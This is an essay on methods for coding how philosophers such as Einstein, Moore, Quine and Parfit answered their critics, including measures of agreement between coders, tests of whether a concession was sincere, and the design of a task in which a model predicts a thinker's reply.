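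Coders can choose a code by asking a few questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the reply makes any claim about the merits of the objection. If it doesn't, the code is *no answer*. In *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms* (1949), Einstein explains that the outlook behind a few of the essays differs so radically from his own that he can say nothing useful about them. Objections in those essays get this code, with a note that he declined to answer. A passage that only refers the reader to another book also gets this code. But if the thinker says the book refutes the objection, that is a claim about the objection's merits and counts as a rejection. A reply that changes the subject or attacks the critic's motives is also *no answer*, and coders should mark it as evasive.

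If the reply does address the merits, coders ask whether it contains a concession, which is a statement that the critic is right about something the thinker had explicitly or implicitly denied. A *full concession* accepts the whole objection. In an example from Purkayastha and colleagues, authors agreed that they could have phrased some passages better and thanked the reviewer for noticing. They accepted the whole objection, but it was trivial, so coders should separately record whether the conceded point was important to the thinker's position.

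A *partial concession* accepts some of the objection and resists the rest. The same code covers a thinker who once asserted a claim and is now undecided about it, since they have lost some confidence in it. Moore's answer to Stevenson shows how much the code can depend on the wording of the objection. His admission that his argument was inconclusive is a full concession if the coders wrote "Moore's argument does not prove his conclusion", but only a partial one if they wrote "Moore's conclusion is false", because he was still inclined to believe the conclusion. This is another reason to list the objections before reading the reply.

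If a reply concedes nothing, coders then decide whether it depends on the critic having misunderstood the thinker. They can test this by crossing out every sentence that corrects the critic's account of the thinker's view. If nothing left answers the objection, they code the reply as *charge of misreading*. For example, Stevenson guessed that Moore could not conceive of disagreement without contradictory opinions, and Moore replied only that he could. If an argument against the objection remains, they code the reply as *rejection*. The cosmologist Georges Lemaître, for instance, defended the cosmological constant, an extra term in the equations of gravitation, after Einstein had given it up. Einstein replied that the term made the theory less simple and that nothing justified it once astronomers had found that the universe was expanding.

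The order in which coders ask the questions matters when a thinker does several things in one reply. The physicists Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli had accused Einstein, in a friendly way, of rigid adherence to classical theory. He answered that, strictly speaking, no complete classical field theory exists, so nobody can adhere to one. He agreed that he adhered rigidly to a programme of describing nature by continuous fields, and defended it. He then admitted, in what he called a confession, that his physical justification for the quantities that describe gravity breaks down at very small scales. Coders who look first for a concession will find this one, which they might miss if they looked first for a misreading and stopped at his complaint about the word "classical". They should code the concession as partial if he had earlier implied that the justification held at every scale.

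Cholbi's strategies don't correspond neatly to these codes. Denial and most deflection are rejections, and modifying a position is normally a concession. Absorbing an objection can look like a concession without being one. *Objections to Utilitarianism* describes a doctor who could kill one man, Chuck, and use his organs to save five people. A utilitarian who "bites the bullet" agrees with the critic that the theory requires the doctor to kill Chuck, but keeps the theory. The code for this reply is rejection, unless the utilitarian had earlier denied that the theory implied this.

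A thinker may also admit that an objection is serious and that they have no answer to it, but argue that it damages every rival theory equally. A reader of Daily Nous placed this kind of reply between deflecting and absorbing. It is best coded as a partial concession if the thinker had presented the theory as free of the problem, and as a rejection otherwise.

### Einstein agrees with Margenau

Einstein's reply to Henry Margenau is harder to code. Margenau remarked that Einstein combined rationalism with extreme empiricism, and Einstein called this "entirely correct". Rationalists give reason a leading role in knowledge, while extreme empiricists try to derive all knowledge from experience, so the remark, though mild, implies a charge of inconsistency.

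Einstein explained the mixture by saying that physicists can invent far too many systems of concepts. To narrow the choice, they tie their concepts as directly as they can to experience, and at this stage their attitude is empiricist. But a single concept or statement can be compared with experience only as part of the whole system. Physicists then realise that no logical path leads from observations to the system, and their attitude becomes more rationalist. If they go too far, they can lose all contact with experience. Einstein concluded that wavering between the extremes seemed unavoidable.

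Coders applying the questions would find that he addressed the objection. To decide whether he conceded anything, they need to know whether he had earlier said or implied that he was consistently a rationalist or consistently an empiricist. If he had, "entirely correct" withdraws that claim and is a partial concession. If he hadn't, he could accept Margenau's description without changing anything he had published. Coders would then record a rejection, because he rejected only the suggestion that mixing the two was a fault.

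Other parts of the reply support this reading. Discussing two other essays, Einstein wrote that a scientist must look like an "unscrupulous opportunist" to anyone with a systematic theory of knowledge. He said the scientist appears at different times as a realist, an idealist, a positivist and perhaps even a Platonist. Einstein seems to have thought that physicists had to work this way, and he did not apologise for it.

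Einstein used the phrase "entirely correct" a second time about the same essay. Margenau had written that quantum mechanics corresponds to ordinary dynamics at the classical level, the level of large objects. Einstein agreed "cum grano salis" (with a grain of salt) and said the grain of salt was what mattered. The quantum description gives a billiard ball or a star a fairly definite position for a long time, but the position eventually becomes blurred. If the description were complete, the object itself would then have no definite position. Einstein took this as a reason to think the description is incomplete, the view Margenau opposed.

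He was blunter about Margenau's account of objectivity, which he said "has not convinced me at all". A program that searched for phrases would count two concessions and one rejection. If Einstein's earlier writings contain nothing that contradicts the remarks he accepted, the correct count is three rejections, and a prediction that "Einstein will say that Margenau is right" would have matched his words twice but been wrong about his stance both times.

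### Courtesy, friendship and lack of space

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness offers an explanation of why people write like this. They argued that people want others to approve of them and not to impose on them, and called these two wants "face". An objection threatens the thinker's face, and rejecting it threatens the critic's. On their theory, people soften a threat more when it is serious, when the other person has more power, and when the two are not close. Greg Myers applied the theory to scientific articles in 1989. Ken Hyland later found that hedges, which are words such as "perhaps" and "seems", can express real doubt, protect the writer from being caught in an error, or leave readers room to disagree. Kargaran and colleagues cite studies of how polite or harsh peer reviews are, and these studies could help coders judge the tone of an objection.

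Coders should count thanks or praise towards a concession only if the thinker names a claim on which the critic was right. Thanks and praise usually come at the start of a reply. The philosopher Michael Huemer opens one by thanking a critic for "fair and helpful comments" and saying that they disagree about little. He then agrees that philosophy advances more slowly than the natural sciences, but denies that the dispute between consequentialism and its rivals goes back to the ancient philosophers. Praise can also come later. Einstein asked the philosopher Hans Reichenbach several hard questions about whether single statements in a physical theory have meaning on their own, then said he could hardly think of a more stimulating basis for a seminar than Reichenbach's essay.

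The same rule helps with more extravagant courtesies. According to the *Introduction to Volume 16* of Einstein's collected papers, he conceded to the philosopher Émile Meyerson on every issue except one, and invited Meyerson to correct him to his heart's content. The invitation is not a concession, because it is not about a specific claim. The one issue he did not concede was whether incorporating electromagnetism into general relativity amounts to reducing it to the structure of space. Einstein said he had not changed his mind about that, so that pair is a rejection however much he conceded elsewhere.

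Hedges can mislead coders in the same way. Einstein rejected Lemaître's arguments by writing that he "must admit" they did not seem sufficiently convincing to him, though that phrase often introduces a confession. Kennard and colleagues give a harder example, in which an author agreed that a certain mathematical approach was not always necessary but insisted that one very common case required it. This is a partial concession only if the paper had claimed that the approach was always necessary. Coders can't tell that from the reply alone, so they also need the thinker's earlier text.

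Friendship can make a reply gentler or sharper. A thinker answering former students in a festschrift has reason to praise their essays, and may leave a weak objection unanswered out of kindness. But Brown and Levinson's theory implies that people who are close need to soften their criticism less, and Einstein's reply fits this. He ended it with an apology for having been rather sharp, and explained that one can really quarrel only with brothers or close friends. Coders should therefore record how the thinker and critic knew each other, without adjusting the code for it.

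Deference can change the form of an answer. Einstein's reply to Reichenbach includes an imaginary conversation between Reichenbach and the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Partway through, Einstein replaced Poincaré with an anonymous "non-positivist", saying he respected Poincaré too much to keep putting words in his mouth. This invented speaker asks Reichenbach the hard questions, and a coder has to decide whether Einstein shared the speaker's views. Einstein almost certainly did, because soon afterwards he argued in his own voice that a theory needs testable consequences only as a whole. A younger philosopher answering a famous critic may show deference more simply, for example by calling an objection "important" and then rejecting it. How to code a concession to such a critic is a separate question from whether the thinker meant it.

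A thinker with only forty words for a reply may state the disagreement and drop the concession, or do the reverse. A bare "I am not convinced" still counts as a rejection, though it contains no argument to predict. Researchers can check whether length matters by comparing long and short replies from the same thinker. If concessions appear mostly in the long ones, some of the short rejections may have left out a partial concession for lack of space.

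An answer to several critics needs a separate code for each critic. Einstein answered Born, Pauli, Heitler, Bohr and Margenau together because they all thought quantum theory had essentially solved the puzzle of particles that also behave like waves. Before disagreeing, he said he fully recognised the theory's importance, which may concede something to a critic who had accused him of undervaluing it but concedes nothing to the others. In *Defend* (2026), which describes a system that drafts replies to reviewers, most of the annotators' disagreements about matching comments to replies arose where one passage answered several comments. The annotators also disagreed about what a passage did when it did several things and one annotator recorded only the main one.

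Einstein's treatment of his critics as a group also makes his silences hard to interpret. He never mentions Philipp Frank, who had written about Einstein, Ernst Mach and logical positivism. Frank's essay may have been one of those whose outlook was too foreign to Einstein, in which case the silence should be coded as "no answer". Or the essay may have arrived after the end of January 1949. Einstein wrote in a postscript that he would not discuss the late essays, so in that case it should be left out of the test, like Gödel's essay on Russell. Letters between Einstein and Schilpp might show when it arrived.

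"You have misread me" can be a polite way to say "you are wrong", because it spares the critic's reputation for good reasoning. Wu and colleagues treat "Reviewer misinterprets" as a sign of deflection. In an even gentler example from Purkayastha and colleagues, authors whose reviewers found their method unclear replied that they had tried to explain it in more detail in section 3. The dataset classes this as rejecting a criticism, although the authors never say that the reviewers are wrong. The crossing-out test separates a real charge of misreading from a rejection that only begins with one. Coders should also check whether the thinker's earlier text supports the charge, because thinkers sometimes revise a view and then complain that the critic has attacked the old version.

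To test how much courtesy affects the coding, researchers could give one pair of coders the full passages and another pair the same passages without the thanks, praise and apologies. If the second pair finds far fewer concessions, the first pair has probably been counting courtesies as concessions.

### How medical researchers answered serious criticism

*Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* (Schriger and Altman, 2010) introduced a study by Gøtzsche and colleagues of how authors answered critics in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Gøtzsche's team looked at the "rapid responses" that readers posted on the journal's website to 350 research papers from October 2005 to September 2007. They counted a criticism as substantive if it described a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. Two editors rated each criticism as minor, moderate or major. The editors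 and the critics then judged separately whether the authors had addressed it fully, partly or not at all.

Readers had raised a substantive criticism against 105 of the papers (30%). The authors replied in 47 of these cases (45%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 54%). They were no more likely to answer severe criticisms than mild ones, since the average severity was 2.2 both for the papers with replies and for the 58 without. The team also found no relation between a criticism's severity and how well the authors answered it, but with only 47 replies, it could easily have missed a modest one.

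The critics, 85% of whom took part, were much less satisfied with the replies than the editors were. Their average score was 2.3, against the editors' 1.4, with higher scores being worse. If 1 meant fully addressed and 3 meant not addressed, the critics' average was slightly worse than partly addressed, and the editors' was closer to fully addressed. The study can't show which group was right. Critics have a stake in their own objections, but they may also notice evasions that editors miss. A study of replies volumes should therefore not use the critics themselves as coders, though it could ask living critics for their opinions and report them separately.

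Schriger and Altman reported that the low reply rate agreed with the few earlier studies. Those who do reply don't always address the criticism. *COMPare* examined researchers' responses to letters about 58 misreported clinical trials and found that personal attacks, distraction and denial were common.

These findings are only an analogy for philosophy. Any reader could post the rapid responses that medical authors ignored, whereas the subject of a replies volume has agreed in advance to answer invited critics. *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus* cites the rule of an international committee of medical editors that authors must respond to substantive criticism of their articles. This rule makes it worse for medicine that more than half did not reply, but the result can't be used to estimate how often a philosopher would pass over an objection. The objections also differ, since a critic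 of a trial may point to a miscounted outcome, which someone can check against the data, while Stevenson's objection to Moore depended on what disagreement is. The editors were also judging whether a reply was adequate, which a stance code does not do, because a reply that rejects an objection can be complete and one that fully concedes it can be careless.

The study suggests that silence is weak evidence about how strong an objection is. If *BMJ* authors ignored severe criticisms about as often as mild ones, coders have no good reason to treat a philosopher's silence as an admission.

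### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code every pair independently. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of pairs to which they give the same code, but some of those matches would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two coders label 100 pairs and agree on 78 of them. Each coder uses rejection 50 times, full concession 5 times, and the other three codes 15 times each. If they had assigned the codes at random in those proportions, both would have chosen rejection for 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the pairs. The same calculation gives 0.0225 for each of the three codes used 15 times, and 0.0025 for full concession. Chance agreement is the sum over all five codes, 0.32. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.46 / 0.68, or about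 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the peer-review studies, Kennard and colleagues report a kappa of 0.479 for their detailed reply labels and 0.513 for whether the author agreed, disputed or did neither. Wu and colleagues report 0.79 for their five categories. Their task was probably easier, because most of their categories depend on whether the authors changed the paper or promised to, and because they had removed the pairs that were hard to match. Judging a philosopher's stance is more like what Kennard's annotators did, so 0.68 would be a good result.

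Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most pairs, if one code is very common. Suppose both coders label 90% of the replies from a stubborn thinker as rejections and 10% as partial concessions. They would then be expected to agree on 82% of the pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33, although they agreed more often than the coders in the first example. Researchers should therefore also report the observed agreement and a table showing which codes the coders confused.

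The table matters because some confusions affect the results more than others. Confusing a rejection with a charge of misreading leaves the number of concessions unchanged, but confusing it with a partial concession changes the main result. Kennard and colleagues found that their annotators often confused answering a question, mitigating a criticism and rejecting one, partly because authors like to present a disagreement as a plain answer. They suggest that people who need higher agreement between annotators first merge mitigation with rejection. That would be a poor choice here because some mitigating replies are partial concessions, which a study of what persuades a thinker needs to keep separate from rejections.

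A high kappa also doesn't show that the coders are right. Both could mistake "entirely correct" for a concession, and their agreement would raise the score. Before the main coding starts, researchers can ask a specialist on the thinker to code a few passages that are easy to misread, then compare the coders' answers with the specialist's.

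## Telling a sincere concession from a tactical one

Two coders can agree that a thinker conceded a point without knowing whether the thinker meant it. Thinkers make tactical concessions for their effect on the debate or on the relationship with the critic, whether or not their own view has changed. The difference matters to researchers who want to know what persuades a thinker, but not to a study that forecasts only the printed words.

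Moore's reply to Stevenson, in the volume edited by Schilpp, gives a reason to start by trusting what thinkers say. Moore explained that a man who says he went to the pictures implies that he believes it, because we have all learned from experience that people nearly always believe what they assert. Lying, he wrote, "though common enough, is vastly exceptional". "My critic is right" is also an assertion, so the same presumption applies. But it is weaker here, because a philosopher who concedes in print may please a friend, look fair-minded or get out of a tiresome argument, while few people gain anything by saying they went to the pictures.

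### Five things that look alike on the page

The most important possibility is *a real change of view*, after which a thinker should stop using the old claim as a premise, revise whatever depended on it, and give the same answer to anyone else who asks. Moore did some of this within a few lines. In an earlier paper he had said that "good", in the sense he cared about, meant "is an experience which is worth having for its own sake". In 1942 he called this a mistake about his own usage, because a state of affairs in which several people have such experiences can be good but isn't itself an experience. He dropped the definition and explained the word in a new way, starting from "better".

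A thinker may also *grant a point for the sake of argument*. Moore did this when he supposed that "wrong" means only "I disapprove", to see what would follow. He never accepted the definition. Someone who grants a point this way should go on to argue about its consequences, and should feel free to deny it later. The thinker hasn't said that the critic is right, so this isn't a concession, but a coder who misses the word "suppose" can easily record it as one.

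Thinkers sometimes *give up a wording* and keep the claim. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore described our duty as producing the greatest possible amount of good. He later noticed that a person who can only reduce evil produces no good, and he called his old phrase an "inexcusably loose and misleading way of speaking". He preferred to say that the world will be better if we do our duty. After such a concession, we can expect the thinker to avoid the old phrase or define it, and otherwise to argue as before.

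In other cases the thinker *gives up a minor claim to protect the central one*. *Principia* also stated that "I am morally bound to perform this action" has the same meaning as a statement about which action makes the world best, and Moore thought this "demonstrably certain". Bertrand Russell objected in a review that the first statement could hardly be just shorthand for the second. In *Ethics* (1912) Moore dropped the claim that the two mean the same and claimed only that each follows from the other, which kept the link between duty and the best outcome. A thinker who does this should defend the central claim as firmly as ever and show that it doesn't depend on the part they gave up. This can be entirely honest, as it seems to have been in Moore's case.

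Finally, a thinker may *declare agreement to end a quarrel*. If the agreement is real, each party should be able to say in their own words what both now accept, and the two accounts should match. At least one of them should also drop a claim they used to make. If they only wanted to end the quarrel, both will probably keep making their old claims and stop mentioning each other.

### Checks that a study can run

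For each concession, a coder should write down what the thinker would have to do differently if the change of view were real. The coder should do this before opening the later books, because someone looking for a fit can find one in almost any later passage.

The main check is whether the thinker's later published work acts on the concession. Coders can record that the work follows the concession, contradicts it or doesn't bear on it. The last category should cover thinkers who never returned to the subject, or returned to it only where the conceded point made no difference. An unchanged reprint of an old book shouldn't count as a contradiction, since the publisher may have reused the plates. Moore's response to Russell passes this check, and readers can confirm it by comparing the two books rather than relying on his memory.

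*Letters and drafts* can show what the thinker said in private. A letter to a third person is usually better evidence than one to the critic, where the thinker may concede a point out of politeness. Drafts can show whether a concession was there from the start or appeared after an editor or friend asked for a gentler tone. These papers sometimes survive. The Moore volume reproduces the first page of his handwritten reply, so researchers could look for the rest of the manuscript.

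Researchers can also check whether the thinker repeats the concession to other critics, especially one they dislike. A replies volume often allows this check because several critics attack the same doctrine. If a thinker admits a fault to a former student but denies it to a rival thirty pages later, they probably made the concession out of kindness to the student.

The remaining check is how much of the thinker's system would have to change. Coders can list the claims in earlier work that depend on the one being given up. The longer the list, the more the thinker has to revise to honour the concession, and the more informative their later conduct is. If the list is empty, the thinker can honour the concession by doing nothing, so a coder learns very little by recording it as "honoured".

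The results belong in a separate column from the stance code. If a thinker later abandons a partial concession, the printed reply still contains it, and a predictor that forecast it was right about the text of the reply.

### Moore concedes more than Stevenson asked for

Moore made two concessions to Stevenson that need to be treated separately. The smaller one concerned an inference in *Ethics*. If "right" and "wrong" only report the speaker's feelings, one man can truly call Brutus's act wrong while another truly calls it right. Moore had inferred that the act would then be both right and wrong, which is absurd. In 1942 he saw that this doesn't follow. If the words only report feelings, anyone who concludes "so the act was wrong" is reporting their own disapproval, which doesn't follow from someone else's.

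Moore spent about four pages on this error and said that Stevenson had convinced him of it. This looks like a real change of view, because he explained the mistake in his own way and at greater length than courtesy required. It would be surprising to find him using the inference again. The concession also did fairly little damage to his position, since he lost one argument against defining "right" by the speaker's feelings but didn't have to accept the definition.

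Moore's report that he was inclined both ways would have done far more damage to his position, because if ethical words don't name characteristics, the doctrine for which he was best known is false. He also went further than Stevenson, who had claimed only that in at least one typical ethical use, a speaker who calls an act right asserts nothing about it except that he approves of it. Moore said he had some inclination to think that in every such use the speaker asserts nothing true or false about the act except that it happened, just as someone who says "Please, shut the door" asserts nothing true or false. He added that Stevenson had given no positive argument for his view and that he couldn't think of one himself. It is hard to see this as a tactic, since someone who wanted to placate a critic would have had no need to volunteer a more damaging version of the objection or to point out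 that the critic hadn't argued for it.

The check on other critics gives a less clear result. Moore turned next to how "good" is related to "ought", which William Frankena had written about, and for the remaining seventy or so pages on ethics he discussed such questions much as he always had. He acknowledged that if the new view were true, everything he was about to say must be either nonsense or false. It didn't seem to him to be either, and he took that as a further, though not conclusive, reason for keeping his old view. These pages show that he had not converted, but he might well have been undecided, as he said he was.

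Then he went back to his old position, so a coder checking his later conduct would have to write "contradicted". But the evidence from 1942 still suggests that he meant what he said. The check measures whether a concession lasted, which is only indirect evidence of sincerity, because people also abandon views they sincerely held.

Moore later remarked that he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider giving up his view. This is weak evidence that his doubt in 1942 was shallow, because he seems to have been habitually baffled by his earlier thinking. Susan Stebbing's essay in the same volume describes a symposium on internal relations at which both speakers based their remarks on Moore's well-known paper on the subject. Moore was surprised by this. He said he couldn't understand what he could possibly have meant by the views in the paper, and he was quite convinced that they were wrong.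 Yet he had presumably taken the paper seriously when he wrote it.

### Quine and the charge of triviality

The next case begins with a point about experiments. A scientist who tests a hypothesis H also relies on auxiliary assumptions A, for example that the instruments work. Together they predict an observation O:

(H and A) entails O

If O doesn't occur, H and A can't both be true, but logic doesn't show which to reject. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics. W. V. Quine later made a stronger claim in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951): "Any statement can be held true come what may", provided we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. The thesis *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis* is about this claim.

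The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum attacked the stronger claim in several papers, including *The falsifiability of theories* (1962). To keep a hypothesis H after a failed prediction, the scientist needs revised assumptions R that, together with H, entail what was observed. Grünbaum argued that logic doesn't guarantee that a suitable R exists. Importantly, R must be "non-trivial", a condition Ariew quotes in an article on Duhem. Without this condition the claim is easy to defend, because anyone can go on saying that buttermilk is poisonous if they are willing to use the word "buttermilk" for arsenic. Ariew also points out that some of the formulations critics attributed to Duhem would have suited Quine better, so nothing Quine conceded should count as a concession on Duhem's behalf.

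Quine answered in a private letter of 1962, which the collection *Can Theories Be Refuted?* printed as *A Comment on Grünbaum's Claim* (1976). He found Grünbaum's case against the non-trivial thesis persuasive, but said the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial. He had needed it only to argue that sentences do not, in general, have their own separate empirical content. For that purpose he didn't mind if someone saved a law by changing the meaning of a word, because he doubted there was a sharp line between changing a meaning and changing a belief. He added that his view was less extreme than the end of "Two Dogmas" made it sound, and referred Grünbaum to *Word and Object* (1960).

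In the letter, Quine is best read as giving up a wording, and perhaps also a minor claim, while keeping his central doctrine that evidence bears on groups of sentences together. His sentence from 1951 doesn't contain the word "non-trivial", and "drastic enough" adjustments could include changes of meaning. If he never held the version that Grünbaum refuted, he had nothing to withdraw except some overstatement. A coder in a hurry might still record a full concession, because Quine called his own thesis trivial.

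Quine's later conduct fits this reading. In "Two Dogmas in Retrospect" (1991) he regretted having stated that doctrine more strongly than he needed to, and he kept a milder version. He was saying in public roughly what he had told Grünbaum privately twenty-nine years before, which counts against the suspicion that he was only being agreeable to a correspondent. It doesn't show that Grünbaum changed Quine's mind, because the book to which Quine referred him was already two years old, so at least some of the softening came before the 1962 paper. Coders should therefore record whether a thinker credits the critic, as Moore credited Stevenson, and should not assume that the objection prompted a lasting concession.

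Quine's agreement also does not settle whether Grünbaum was right. *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis* argues that the strong claim can be defended against Grünbaum's attacks. If so, Quine may have sincerely conceded more than he had to, and a predictor that forecast a firm defence would have been wrong about his reply even if logic supported that defence.

### Parfit's agreement with Railton and Gibbard

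Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, believed that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them, and that truths about what matters are not the kind of facts science studies. In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) rejected two rival families of theory as "close to Nihilism". Naturalists such as Peter Railton hold that facts about what is right or good are natural facts. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard explain moral claims by the states of mind they express, which for Gibbard are roughly plans about what to do.

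Railton, Gibbard and others responded to Parfit in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection edited by Peter Singer. Parfit replied in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), where the tone had changed completely. Its chapter titles include "Railton's Resolution of our Disagreements" and "Gibbard's Resolution of our Disagreements". Parfit wrote that he and Gibbard had settled their two deepest disputes and that each now accepted some version of the other's main claim. The publisher's description, reproduced on Schweitzer Online, calls this a "happy convergence" and presents it as support for the truth of the theories.

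The agreement depends on the word "property". An equilateral triangle has three equal sides and an equiangular triangle has three equal angles. Any triangle that is one must also be the other, so on one way of counting, these are a single property. On a finer way of counting they are two, because the descriptions differ. Parfit used the finer count, which he called the "description-fitting sense", for rightness. Even if all and only the right acts had some natural property, such as minimising suffering, rightness would be a second property in this sense. He added that such properties are not "ontologically weighty", by which he roughly meant that accepting them doesn't add anything to what the universe contains.

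The volume includes long replies by Railton and Gibbard, so readers can compare Parfit's account of the agreement with theirs. The review "On What Matters, Volume III" in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes what each granted. Railton had no objection to using "property" in the finer sense, so long as nobody treated the extra "properties" as real things. Gibbard suggested that if Parfit meant by a description-fitting property what Gibbard meant by the concept of a property, they had little left to dispute. He also wrote that he couldn't tell clearly from Parfit's formulation what Parfit meant.

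Railton and Gibbard each conditionally accepted a way of talking, and neither would have to change much of his system. Railton could still believe that there is one property where Parfit had wanted two, and Gibbard could still explain moral judgements as he always had. The reviewer finds them "more concessive, at least in tone" than Parfit's other critics, but thinks Railton's answer doesn't exactly resolve the original disagreement. A coder who had only Parfit's chapter titles would have recorded both replies as large concessions, probably wrongly.

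Parfit may have conceded more than either of them. The reviewer points out that if his non-natural properties are only ways of thinking about properties, the difference between the natural and the normative lies in the mind, and reality is just as his opponents had described it. Parfit doesn't seem to have drawn this conclusion. He began the volume by restating his main objections to naturalism, and told Railton that he could accept nearly everything said in its support except naturalism itself. In separate replies to other critics, Parfit (2017) still defended non-natural truths that have no robust ontological implications. He may have written those replies before the third volume, which came out the same year, so they are weak evidence about whether he would have repeated the new agreement to everyone.

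Parfit had strong reasons to want agreement. In the third volume he wrote that he was deeply worried by disagreements with people who seemed as likely as he was to be right, because a dispute he couldn't resolve might give him reason to doubt his own view. Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, a memoir for the British Academy, writes that the wish to show that apparent opponents "really" agreed became a dominant motive. Dancy traces this motive to a 1997 paper in which Parfit argued that two rival accounts of what it is to act for a reason were both correct, a claim Dancy found very implausible. Parfit seems to have been sincere, and his wish for agreement doesn't make the agreement false. But his account of what Railton and Gibbard had given up is unreliable, so researchers should code those concessions from Railton's and Gibbard's own replies.

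Parfit died in early January 2017, before the volume appeared, so he left no later work to show what he would have done with the agreement. Coders have to mark his side "silent". Railton and Gibbard outlived him, so coders can check their later work to see whether they kept using the finer sense of "property" after the exchange.

### Refusals that don't last

A thinker can also reject an objection in print and accept it later, as Parfit's case shows. According to Mark Schroeder's *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, a chapter in Singer's collection, Parfit's strategy in 2011 could succeed only if he showed that everyone who seemed to disagree with him either lacked the concepts needed to disagree or didn't really accept their own theory. By the third volume he had decided that he had misunderstood several of these people, including Railton and Gibbard, and he credited another contributor, Larry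 Temkin, with advising him to look for what was right in opposing views. Researchers who took his earlier rejections as his considered view would have misjudged how he regarded his opponents, though he never accepted naturalism.

A critic may also influence a thinker who never prints a reply. In the 1990s Dancy was assembling a book of essays on Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, and Parfit began writing replies. They grew until the project needed three volumes. Parfit eventually decided that the material would be better as an independent work and withdrew, and the critics' essays came out in 1997 as *Reading Parfit*, without replies. According to Dancy, trying to answer these critics was part of what turned Parfit towards the subjects of *On What Matters*. A study of printed replies would have to omit the book, although its essays seem to have affected Parfit more than most objections affect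 their targets.

Researchers should therefore follow up a random sample of rejections as well as the concessions. Rejections are usually more common, so even a low rate of reversal can matter. In a hypothetical collection of 200 rejections and 30 concessions, if thinkers later reversed 5% of the rejections and withdrew 20% of the concessions, there would be ten reversed rejections and six withdrawn concessions. Researchers who followed only the concessions would find just the six, and might conclude that thinkers who reconsider always return to their old views.

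### Reporting what later work leaves open

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a study finds 30 concessions and checks them all against later publications. The thinkers stand by 18 of them, contradict 6 and never mention the other 6. If the study leaves out those last 6, it can report that 18 out of 24, or 75%, held. That assumes the missing concessions would have turned out like the others, which nobody knows. Thinkers may avoid a subject on which they gave way reluctantly, or they may have died before returning to it.

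Reporting the two extremes is safer. If none of the silent concessions held, the share is 18/30, or 60%. If all of them held, it is 24/30, or 80%. So between 60% and 80% of these concessions held. Finding more letters or later articles would narrow that range, but adding new concessions with the same share of silent cases would not.

These bounds describe only the 30 concessions in the study. Researchers who want to generalise to other replies also have to allow for sampling error. If the 30 were independent draws from a larger population, a standard 95% interval would be about 42% to 75% for the lower bound and about 63% to 90% for the upper. If ten of them come from Moore, they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is larger.

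The share of concessions that held is also a different measure from the share that were sincere. Suppose two of the six contradicted concessions resemble Moore's, with good evidence that the thinker meant them at the time. Adding those two to the 18 that thinkers honoured in later work gives a lower figure of 20/30, or 67%. Including the six silent cases gives an upper figure of 26/30, or 87%. Both figures assume that every honoured concession was sincere and that the other four contradicted ones were not. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a thinker can keep up a tactical concession for years to avoid embarrassment. The study should therefore print the three counts next to any range, so that readers can apply their own assumptions.

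### Whether the reply gives the considered view

A reply is arguably strong evidence of a thinker's considered view. The thinker usually knows the work better than anyone, including the parts a critic has overlooked, and can see what else they would have to give up if the objection succeeded. They have also had to face the objection. Schilpp wrote in his preface to the Moore volume that no man could have tried harder than Moore did. Moore's reply runs to about 140 pages, and he spent nearly twenty of them on whether "right" names a characteristic at all, which is longer than all but a very few people ever think about an objection.

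But the thinker is also defending a reputation, often late in life and on an editor's deadline. Moore was about 69 when the book appeared. An old philosopher who has taught a doctrine for forty years has an obvious motive to find it sound, and little time left to rebuild it if it isn't.

The reasons for trusting authors' replies and the reasons for doubting them are both somewhat weaker than they look. Authors know their own work less well than one would expect. Moore couldn't reconstruct what he had meant in his paper on internal relations, and he had misdescribed his own use of "good", the most important word in his ethics. Age and reputation can also make an author more willing to concede. By 1942 Moore had retired from his Cambridge chair and had no promotion to lose, which may have made it easier to admit that he didn't know. Deadlines at least get replies written. Parfit had years to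 answer the critics in Dancy's collection, with a very tolerant publisher, and as a result he published no replies to them.

A reply is therefore decent evidence of what the thinker believed when they wrote it, and weaker evidence of what they would believe after more thought. How much weaker depends partly on whether they gave reasons, because they can reread a reason years later and find that it still persuades them. Moore explained why he retracted the inference in *Ethics*, and anyone can check his explanation. But he had no positive reason to give for his inclination towards Stevenson's view, so when the inclination faded, his reply contained no argument that could revive it.

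## Setting the prediction task and scoring the answers

Once coders have cut and coded the pairs, researchers must choose a specific prediction task. "Predict Moore's reply to Stevenson" could mean picking the real reply from a set of candidates, estimating the probability that Moore concedes, listing his arguments, or answering questions about them. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and it can pass any of them without much information about Moore.

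### What the predictor receives and returns

The predictor should receive the thinker's writings up to the date of the reply, the critic's whole essay, and the coders' statement of one objection from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, follow a similar rule when they train models to write as particular people do in chats and on Reddit. They provide a history of some of each person's earlier messages, which excludes the conversation being tested and the person's real answer. When they replaced the messages with a short model-written description of the person, the imitations seemed about as lifelike but matched less of what the person had actually said. A study of Moore's arguments should therefore supply his books rather than a one-page summary of his philosophy.

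The predictor also needs to know roughly how long the reply is and how it is organized, because the thinker knew these things while writing. A model that predicts three pages from Russell on every objection will include arguments he had no room for. But researchers shouldn't reveal the length of the passage that answers the objection being tested. A length of zero would mean "no answer", and a length of forty words would make a detailed concession unlikely. Researchers can more safely state the length of the whole reply, the number of essays it answers, and whether the thinker takes the essays one at a time.

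Researchers should score the objections that coders added late separately, because "no answer" was never a possible outcome for them.

The predictor returns a probability for each of the five stance codes, a list of up to five reply points, a probability of "yes" for each of several questions, and a choice from the line-up. Researchers should record the stance forecast and the list before showing the predictor the questions or the line-up, because the questions reveal part of the reply and the line-up includes the reply itself. They should also start a fresh session for each task.

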